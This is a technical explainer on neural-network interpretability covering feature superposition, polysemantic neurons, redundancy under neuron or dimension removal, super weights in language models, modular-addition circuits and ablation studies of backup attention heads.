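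*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this code with one that uses the neuron only for $f_1$ and always decodes $f_2$ as off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, the dedicated neuron makes $p$ errors per input on average and the shared neuron makes $2p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, that is 0.1 errors against 0.02, but sharing is worse when $p > 0.5$. The ReLU is essential, because without it the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

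### The toy-model study

The current use of the term "superposition" comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Others had already suggested that networks might store extra features this way, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew exactly what the features were.

Each input $x$ was a list of $n$ features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tried to reconstruct it as

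$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The bias $b$ can be negative, which removes small amounts of positive interference. Training reduced the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on features the researchers had designated as more important.

A network with five dimensions, trained on 20 features that were always present, kept the five most important and dropped the rest. A network without the ReLU did the same however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser, in directions no longer at right angles. In a smaller experiment with five features in two dimensions, the network stored two features when none were sparse. It stored four, in two opposite pairs, when each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was zero 90 per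 cent of the time.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to full-sized networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for feature superposition in four families of language models, ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the model's final layer, which gives every token a score. These models fit tens of thousands of tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token directions was about $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy models, overlaps of this size make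 the error fall in proportion to $1/m$, and the language models' errors fell in proportion to about $1/m^{0.91}$.

If tokens are features, this is good evidence of feature superposition in the final layer. It is weaker evidence that training arranges the directions in any special way, because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where the features are harder to identify.

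Networks' ability to compute with features stored this way is also less certain than their ability to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had added a mixture of the inputs to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when this mixture was removed.

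Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a similar network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Whether inputs come to share neurons can therefore depend on how training penalises errors.

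The biggest revision is that interference can help. Most of the original experiments used features that varied independently, so interference was only a nuisance. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The network gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, and the overlap made its readings more accurate. For example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. In 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network recovered the word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

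The directions for the twelve months formed a circle with no two at right angles, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered the months almost perfectly. Most words were harder to recover. In a network with 800 dimensions, and by a looser standard, 522 words could be recovered without a ReLU and another 4,073 only with one.

A circle isn't always a sign of feature superposition. Networks that learn clock arithmetic also arrange numbers in circles, but Prieto and colleagues explain that these networks represent two features, the sine and cosine of an angle, in two dimensions.

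### Two features on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the values

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is the sum-and-difference code from earlier with a change of scale, so it has full superposition in the older sense.

It has no feature superposition, because there are only as many features as dimensions. The directions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, which are at right angles. If we turn on $f_1$ alone, both neurons have the value 0.71, and the reading for $f_2$ is $(0.71-0.71)/\sqrt2 = 0$. Elhage and colleagues also note that every neuron can take part in representing every input without any superposition in their sense.

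The Fourier transform is a larger example. It is the clearest case of full superposition in the older sense, but it has no feature superposition, because it turns $N$ samples into $N$ coefficients and the directions that correspond to different samples are all at right angles.

### Three features on two neurons

Now suppose the two neurons have to represent three features. We can give the features the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The table shows the neurons' values and the reading for each feature.

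| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning on one feature gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU removes these negative readings, so the code recovers any single feature exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both on, their readings are half as strong as they should be. When all three are on equally, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this from an empty input.

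This code has feature superposition, and its features also share neurons. Some sharing is unavoidable whenever there are more features than neurons, because each feature has to affect at least one neuron. But not every neuron has to be shared. We could put two features on neuron 1 in opposite directions and the third on neuron 2.

(As before, this assumes that the features can vary one at a time.)

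Feature superposition doesn't imply equipotentiality either. If neuron 1 has the value −0.5, feature 2 or feature 3 could be on. Neuron 2's value is enough to tell the three features apart if exactly one is on at full strength, but not if their strengths can vary. A value of 0 could then mean that feature 1 is on at any strength, or that nothing is on.

Rotating the three directions together doesn't solve this, because the features' effects on any one neuron always add up to zero. So either one feature has no effect on that neuron, or two features push it the same way. When two push it the same way, a weak signal from one can look just like a stronger signal from the other.

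Rotation also shows how the two kinds of superposition differ. If we rotate the sum-and-difference code by 45 degrees, each feature gets its own neuron. Some rotation will do this whenever all the feature directions are at right angles. If any two directions overlap, no rotation can give every feature its own neurons, because directions that use separate neurons are always at right angles.

Some researchers therefore define superposition by overlap. Prieto and colleagues require that every feature overlap at least one other and that a single decoder recover all of them accurately enough. Two features 60 degrees apart on two neurons meet this definition, although there are no more features than neurons. Stretching and rotating the space could make these two features perpendicular, but it couldn't make three features in two dimensions all perpendicular to one another.

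The neurons' axes matter in layers that apply a ReLU or similar function to each neuron separately. In layers without such a function, we could rotate all the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and the network would behave exactly as before. Whether neurons are shared in such a layer depends only on which axes we use to describe it, while the angles between features stay the same under rotation.

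### Polysemantic neurons

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as legal documents and photographs of boats. Polysemantic neurons led researchers to propose feature superposition as an explanation for why so many neurons are hard to interpret. But polysemanticity is an observation about individual neurons, and it could arise in other ways.

In the sum-and-difference code, both neurons are polysemantic if the two features are unrelated, even though there is no feature superposition. If the features were spaniels and terriers, they would share the neurons in the same way, but we would probably say that the neurons responded to dogs.

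A calculation may also require mixed neurons. A network can multiply two numbers using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

which for 5 and 3 gives $(64-4)/4 = 15$. A neuron that computes $x+y$ responds to both numbers, even if the layer has plenty of room to represent them separately.

Neurons can also end up polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which every feature could have had its own neuron, but several features sometimes started on the same neuron because of the random starting weights and stayed there through training. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

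Judging what a neuron responds to is also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that produced the strongest responses and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

### Composition and superposition

In a 2023 note, Olah divides distributed codes differently, by distinguishing superposition from composition. His examples, borrowed from Thorpe, are four ways for on-off neurons to represent an object with one of four shapes and one of four colours.

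| Thorpe's name | How the code works | Neurons | Olah's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | Neither |
| Semi-local | One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | Composition |
| Semi-distributed | A combination of neurons for each colour and each shape | Fewer than 8 | Both |
| Highly distributed, or dense | A pattern over all the neurons for each coloured shape | 4 | Superposition |

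Olah argues that superposition is a separate strategy from composition, which builds an object's code from the codes of its features. If so, these codes do not fit on a single scale from local to distributed.

He also argues that the two compete for the same states. Four on-off neurons have 16 joint states. If any combination of features can occur, that is enough for only four on-off features, which have 16 combinations. If at most two features can be on at once, there is room for five, which also have 16 combinations: one with no features on, five with one on and ten with two on. If at most one can be on, there is room for fifteen. These figures count only the available states, and a single layer might not be able to read the features from them easily. Sparse features leave many combinations unused, so a code can combine features and still fit more of them than it has neurons.

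Olah's division doesn't match the older notion of superposition. In the semi-local code, the neuron for *green* helps represent all four green objects, and each object uses two neurons. If we count objects as the entities, the code satisfies the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. Olah says it has no superposition because he counts colours and shapes as the features, each of which has its own neuron.

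He also mentions a third kind of distributed representation, a rotated version of a code that we wouldn't otherwise consider distributed. He sets it aside as trivial because rotation doesn't change the geometry of the features. The sum-and-difference code and the Fourier transform both belong in this category. Calling it trivial is reasonable if a later layer can undo the rotation, since no information is lost. It is less reasonable if a neuron fails, because losing one neuron of an unrotated two-feature code destroys only one feature, while losing one neuron of the sum-and-difference code leaves both uncertain.

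Equipotentiality is a separate distinction from Olah's categories. None of Thorpe's codes is equipotential if each neuron counts as one part. In the local code, an active neuron identifies the object, but an inactive one leaves fifteen possibilities. In the dense code, a neuron that half the objects activate leaves eight possibilities, whether it is active or not.

We can make any of these codes equipotential by storing it twice and treating each copy as a part. Two copies of the dense code use eight neurons, and either set of four identifies the object. There are still more objects than neurons, so the code keeps its superposition in Olah's sense. Two copies of the semi-local code use sixteen neurons and still represent objects by composition. Copying uses neurons that could have represented more features.

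### Activations and weights

Feature superposition concerns the activations a network produces for a particular input. In McClelland and Rumelhart's memory model, the stored traces instead share the weights, which change only when the network is learning.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction between the "feature level" superposition they study and the "model level" superposition that Cheung and colleagues studied, in which one set of weights holds several independent models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also mentions training a single network on several unrelated tasks to get more functions out of the same architecture.

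Activations can be superposed even when weights are not. In the three-feature code, the features share two neurons, but each of the six weights connecting features to neurons belongs to a single feature. If we set feature 3's two weights to zero, the neurons respond to features 1 and 2 exactly as before.

The small memory network that stored patterns A (+ + − −) and B (+ − + −) is the reverse case. Both patterns contributed to every weight, but if we treat the patterns as features, there is no feature superposition. There are only two features on four units, and their directions are at right angles, because multiplying the patterns entry by entry and adding the results gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$.

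## How much of a network's content can be recovered from part of its code?

A layer of a network is strictly equipotential only if every neuron carries everything the layer represents. Ordinary layers are far from this, but they may still have graded equipotentiality. We can measure it by keeping a random share of the neurons and testing how much of the layer's content we can recover from those alone.

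### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tried this on networks trained to classify photographs. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) to do a new task using only the activations of randomly chosen neurons in a network's penultimate layer. They compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

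One of the networks, ResNet50, has 2,048 neurons in that layer. Using a random 20 per cent of them, the probe sorted small pictures into ten classes with an accuracy within 5 per cent of the full layer's. Different random picks gave almost the same result, so the information was not confined to a few neurons that most picks would have missed.

The table shows roughly what share of the neurons a probe needed to keep 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy.

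| Network | Neurons in the layer | 10 everyday classes | 37 breeds of pet | 100 everyday classes | 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The same ResNet50 layer needs about 200 neurons for pets and about 1,600 for flowers. Tasks with more classes tend to need more neurons, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the last two tasks have almost the same number of classes.

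A random subset of neurons works because the underlying quantities share neurons. Suppose all 2,048 neurons are different mixtures of the same 50 quantities. Any 50 neurons then give 50 equations in 50 unknowns, which is normally enough to solve for everything. Real activations are noisier, but Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found something similar. Once they kept more than about 20 per cent of the neurons, a random set of $k$ neurons did about as well as the $k$ directions along which the activations varied most. If each of the 50 quantities had its own block of neurons, a small random sample could miss some of the blocks.

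A layer also needs to be wide. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in the penultimate layer, the probes needed nearly all of them. Training methods designed to spread information out made little difference. For example, varying the dropout rate from 10 to 80 per cent had almost no effect on how many neurons the probes needed, even though dropout switches off random neurons during training and so should make a network less reliant on any one of them.

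The table's figures show better recovery than the graded measure defined at the start would, because they average over random choices of parts and over all the classes in a task, while that measure uses the worst choice of parts and the worst-recovered item. Averages can hide large losses on single classes, and Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that a few classes accounted for most of the loss.

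### Half of an embedding

A text *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so search systems use embeddings to find the documents closest to a query. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the numbers from the embeddings of six models and tested the shortened embeddings on 26 tasks, repeating the deletion ten times.

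On classification tasks, the halved embeddings kept between 95 and 98 per cent of the original score. On retrieval, five of the models kept between 95 and nearly 100 per cent. The sixth, Contriever, kept 87 per cent, an exception to the paper's headline claim of a loss below 10 per cent.

We can explain much of this by treating the numbers that remain as a random sample. A search system typically scores a document by multiplying its embedding by the query's, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Two documents' scores therefore differ by a sum of many small differences, one for each dimension. If we keep a random share $s$ of $d$ dimensions, our estimate of the average difference has a typical error of

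$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s\,d}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences across dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, the error is about $0.03\sigma$ if we keep half of them, $0.09\sigma$ if we keep a tenth and $0.31\sigma$ if we keep a hundredth. Documents whose scores are far apart stay in the right order, while close contests become unreliable. (The same arithmetic made it possible to identify the strings in a majority vote from 1 per cent of its bits.)

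Takeshita and colleagues favour a different explanation, that random deletion removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones, so the effects partly cancel. When they removed one dimension at a time, they found many "degrading" dimensions, whose removal raised the score. In the model E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions were degrading on the classification tasks.

This may be part of the answer, but the individual effects were tiny. Removing any single dimension left E5-large's score between about 0.714 and 0.715, and differences that small can easily arise by chance. The overlap between tasks is also weak evidence. In one model, just over 20 per cent of the dimensions were degrading on five of the 13 retrieval datasets. If each dimension independently had a 40 per cent chance of being degrading on each dataset, we would expect 22 per cent to be degrading on exactly five. The sampling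 argument also predicts that embeddings will survive random deletion even if every dimension is useful.

### Halving a language model's last layer

Takeshita and colleagues also removed either the first or the last half of the final activations of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A model uses these activations to score every possible next token. The table gives a range when the two results differ.

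| Test | Llama, all | Llama, half | Qwen, all | Qwen, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.1 | 58.0–58.6 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76.4 | 0.9–1.4 | 76.6 | 1.1–4.5 |

Qwen's multiple-choice score barely changed. Llama kept about 85 per cent of its score, but only about 77 per cent of its advantage over guessing, which gives 25 per cent on a test with four options.

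We can learn almost nothing from the SQuAD results about what the missing half contained. Both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half the researchers removed. A model that declined every question would also score 50.07, because 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in SQuAD's development set have no answer in the passage. The intact models scored hardly any better, which is why the results look like nearly perfect survival.

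Arithmetic accuracy collapsed in both models. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rank the right option above three others. To solve a word problem, it has to write out a solution, choosing each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and one bad choice can ruin everything after it. If a damaged model chose acceptably 95 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 of its hundred-token solutions would contain no bad choices. Fairly mild damage to each prediction could therefore cause the collapse, but the halved activations didn't carry everything the model needed.

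### Coarse and fine content

Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only about 3.3 bits. A layer's response to a photograph of a dog may represent the dog's pose, the colour of its coat and the sofa behind it as well as its class, and a probe can still identify the class when all those other details have been lost.

Text embeddings can be heavily compressed and still work well for classification. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut the embeddings of two models to eight dimensions, 0.2 per cent of the original number, with very little loss on classification tasks. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) both reduces the number of dimensions and stores each number less precisely. Three of the models it tested kept at least 99 per cent of their classification performance with embeddings that took up less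 than 0.1 per cent of the original storage.

Retrieval declined most in the same experiments. One model, gte-Qwen2, classified nearly as well as before with 256 dimensions, but its retrieval had already deteriorated at 1,024. With 0.01 per cent of the storage, none of the five models kept half of its retrieval score. Some loss is unavoidable at such sizes. An embedding of eight bits has only 256 possible values, so in a collection of a million documents, an average of about 3,900 would share each value. Such an embedding might separate documents about sport from those about politics, but it can't identify a single match report.

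A cleverer choice of dimensions doesn't remove the limit. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) describes an experiment that trained new embeddings of each size, rather than shortening existing ones, to answer a million questions of the form "Is A closer to B or to C?" When the embeddings had far fewer dimensions than the artificial data, accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

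### Choosing the parts

Success with a chosen subset of a layer's neurons is not evidence of equipotentiality. If one neuron held the answer and the others were used for something else, a subset chosen to include that neuron would be enough, while most small random subsets would be useless. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that two or three well-chosen dimensions of BERT, an older language model, did about as well as all of them on every task tested except one. BERT had been fine-tuned for these tasks, and if a task has only two possible answers, training can put the answer into a single number.

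Removing chosen parts is a harder test than removing random ones. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a probe that used 9,216 neurons to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. For each generator, the researchers selected between 53 and 92 especially useful neurons and replaced their activations with averages. For five generators, this did little or no more harm than doing the same to random neurons. For the sixth, performance fell by about one percentage point. Thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information. The result is good evidence of redundancy for a single yes-or-no item, although the researchers removed only about 1 per cent of the neurons.

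Neurons can substitute for one another even when they aren't equally important. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons involved in matching "an" with words that begin with a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons of the same type in six layers of the model, then tested all 64 combinations of the six. One neuron mattered most, but smaller groups of the others could make up for its loss. Redundancy varied across other groups of neurons, with some having more and some less.

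We can also remove directions from the activation space instead of individual neurons. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) does this in models that match images with text. Removing directions identified as noise didn't affect how well the models classified photographs, but removing the same number of random directions usually made them worse, and one model became much worse. Many of the dimensions in such an embedding are unnecessary, so its size alone is a poor guide to how much of it can be removed without harm.

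### Super weights

The missing parts discussed so far have been activations. A network's weights contain what it has learned, and losing even one can be disastrous.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's almost seven billion weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish. They called this weight a *super weight* and compared its removal with that of 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token.

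| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an input that is already large, creating an enormous activation. Connections that skip over later layers carry this activation through the rest of the network at the same strength, whatever the prompt. Restoring the activation by hand after removing the super weight recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy (last row). Without the super weight, the model is more likely to predict common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent, while the damaged model's top prediction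 was "the", at 9 per cent.

Without the super weight, Llama's other weights still carry almost all of the network's content, including its knowledge of winter. Removing the weight is like unplugging a record player, which silences every record without erasing any of them. A weight stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so someone who had lost it could try each one and keep the value that made the model assign ordinary text the highest probability. The experiment instead sets the weight to zero and runs the damaged network as it is, which is a much stricter test than asking what the best possible decoder could recover.

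The test matters in practice because people want to run networks, and by this standard the weights are far from interchangeable. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that removes at least half of the weights from large language models with little loss of accuracy, but it selects which weights to remove. If we removed a random half, a given super weight would survive only half the time, and all six super weights in Phi-3-mini would survive less than 2 per cent of the time. If we removed only 1 per cent of the weights at random, all six would survive 94 per cent of the time, so a network can withstand a lot of random damage and still fail if it loses a few particular weights.

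*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight reduced accuracy on a four-option science test from 80 per cent to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73 to 61 per cent, even though its perplexity rose from under 10 to over 42,000, so a multiple-choice test again showed little of the damage.

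In five other models, removing the two largest weights of the relevant type had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that not every language model has the weakness. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and had already shown that removing larger weights can be harmless. The result shows that size is a poor guide to finding super weights, and the five models may still have them elsewhere.

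Much larger parts of a network can also differ in importance. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are crucial to these models.

The contrast with embeddings seems to depend more on position in the network than on the difference between weights and activations. A single activation can be critical too, since the super weight has much of its effect through one huge activation. An embedding is the end of a computation, so its missing entries affect only a comparison or a small classifier. Takeshita and colleagues found that removing the dimensions with unusually extreme values from embeddings made almost no difference in five of their six models. The super weight comes near the start, and every later layer has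 adapted to its effects during training.

### Addition modulo 113

The whole content of a language model's layer is hard to specify. This is easier for small networks that do arithmetic, because we know exactly what they need to represent.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda (not the Vedant Nanda of the photograph experiments), Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 70 is 120, so the answer is 7. They then worked out how the network computed the answer.

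The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. It does this at several *frequencies*. At frequency $k$, adding 1 to a number turns the hand by $k$ hours. The network combines the angles for $a$ and $b$ to get the angle for $a+b$, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

The real network gives the frequencies somewhat different strengths. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the waves reinforce one another there.

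In principle, one frequency is enough to identify the correct answer. Because 113 is prime, each of the 113 possible answers corresponds to a different angle at that frequency.

But with only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. Suppose the answer is 7 and the network uses only frequency 14. The wrong answer 15 is 8 too large, which turns the hand by $14 \times 8 = 112$ hours, one hour short of a full circle. It therefore scores about 0.9985, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same mistake turns the hand almost to the opposite side and scores −0.99. Adding the two waves rules out 15, though other wrong answers remain close.

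The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows, assuming all the waves have equal strength.

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Score of the best wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

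A network could make up for a small margin by multiplying all its scores. To put the right answer 10 points ahead, it would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but five waves by only about 4. Training penalised large weights, so using several waves incurred a much smaller penalty than using one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4. A modulus ten times larger needs about two more. The paper also found that networks can learn to use a single frequency, but rarely do.

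Ablations confirmed that the network uses the five frequencies to compute its answers. The sine and cosine at each frequency make up ten directions in a layer with 512 neurons. The loss below measures how badly the network predicts the answer, and giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| What the network could use | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | 0.00000024 |
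| Only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

If we count directions as the parts, this layer is the opposite of equipotential, because a chosen 2 per cent of the space contains the whole answer and the other 98 per cent hurts performance.

The result is different if we count each frequency as a part. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that removing any one of the five caused a significant rise in loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network therefore needs all five for its near-perfect confidence, but in the idealised calculation the right answer still scores highest whichever one we remove, by between 0.76 and 1.46. Each frequency carries the whole answer in principle, and the extra ones make it easier to read. The answer is also a single item of less than 7 bits, so the network has room to repeat it.

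Individual neurons are a third case. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency, and 44 of those followed frequency 14. One neuron can't identify the answer, because a wave takes the same value on its way up as on its way down. A random half of the neurons would almost certainly include many that follow each frequency. But someone who knew which neurons to remove could eliminate frequency 14 by removing those 44, less than 9 per cent of the layer.

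How many neurons take part depends on the training method as well as the task. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31. Their networks had two layers of 256 neurons, and they measured how evenly the first layer shared its influence on the next. If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

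For example, four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as $2^2/2 = 2$ effective neurons. The layer had about 154 effective neurons with a standard training method, and about 254 when every neuron received a learning signal of the same size. Both networks used the same wave-based method of addition. The first got 99.8 per cent of new sums right, and the second got 97.6 per cent.

The more evenly spread network was more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted random neurons. The concentrated one was easier to prune and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons it had hardly used before. Resistance to damage isn't always worth having, because the neurons that provide it could be used for something else.

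### Recovering everything a layer represents

For larger networks, the closest thing to a test of the whole content is CKA, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues used it to compare random subsets of neurons with the full layer in a ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately distorted pictures. A random 10 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.9.

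CKA can be high even when useful information is missing, because the largest variations in the activations dominate it, and a small variation can be the only thing that separates two species of flower. In the ordinary ResNet50, CKA changed in much the same way on all four sets of pictures, but the share of neurons that the probes needed ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

Feature superposition should make full recovery harder, because a layer that uses it has less redundancy than one that repeats a few features many times. If the features have random directions, removing half of the neurons doubles the average squared overlap between them. A decoder may still find the strongest features, but it will have more trouble with weak features and with inputs that contain many features at once.

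Wide layers in current networks therefore have graded equipotentiality for contents such as the class of an object or the topic of a passage, at the scale of a random tenth to a half of their neurons. The evidence doesn't extend to single neurons or to everything a layer represents, and a language model could not do arithmetic with only half of its final activations.

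## What do probes, ablations and learned dictionaries reveal about each property?

The experiments on random subsets of neurons measured graded equipotentiality fairly directly, but researchers run most experiments on trained networks for other reasons. They remove a component to find out what it does (an ablation), train a probe to see whether a property is readable, or fit a learned dictionary to break the activations into features. The results often look like evidence about how a network distributes its content, but very different codes can produce the same result.

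### Removing a part without effect

If a network behaves as before when we switch off one unit, the other units may have the same content, the unit may have been unused, or later units may have compensated. For example, suppose a toy network scores the answer "Mary" by adding up the outputs of three units, P, B and N. When Mary is the right answer, P outputs 2, B outputs however much P falls short of 2, and N always outputs 0, so the score stays at 2 whichever unit we switch off.

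| Units removed | Output of P | Output of B | Output of N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| P | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| N | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| P and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |

We can remove any one of the three units without lowering the score, but the code isn't equipotential, because the units don't each carry a copy of the answer. In the intact network, B is 0 whether or not Mary is right, so reading B alone would give us no information about whether she is.

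Removing P and B together shows that B matters and N doesn't. To find out whether B is a copy or a backup, we can remove P while holding B at its original output. If B were a copy, it would already have been producing the answer, so the score would not drop. The score drops to 0, so B is a backup.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran both tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads contribute much of this margin, yet removing them only reduced it to 2.29. After this removal, eight backup heads identified in earlier research increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

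When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the eight backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response produced part of the recovery. The remaining margin of about 1.7 came from other components and from whatever the backups were already contributing.

They also tried to find the backup heads without knowing in advance which they were, by ranking every head by how much more its removal mattered after the main heads had been removed. A true backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network. As a control, they repeated the ranking after removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the main heads. Its accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, so the original ranking was not just detecting heads that respond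 to any disturbance.

Compensation of this kind is common. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of various sizes and families also compensate for the removal of many individual attention heads, though usually incompletely.

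However, the apparent backups may already be active before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these components are counterweights, which oppose a signal in the intact network in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like compensation. The researchers tested this idea on four language models judging whether statements were true, by gradually changing the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, whereas the response of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise.

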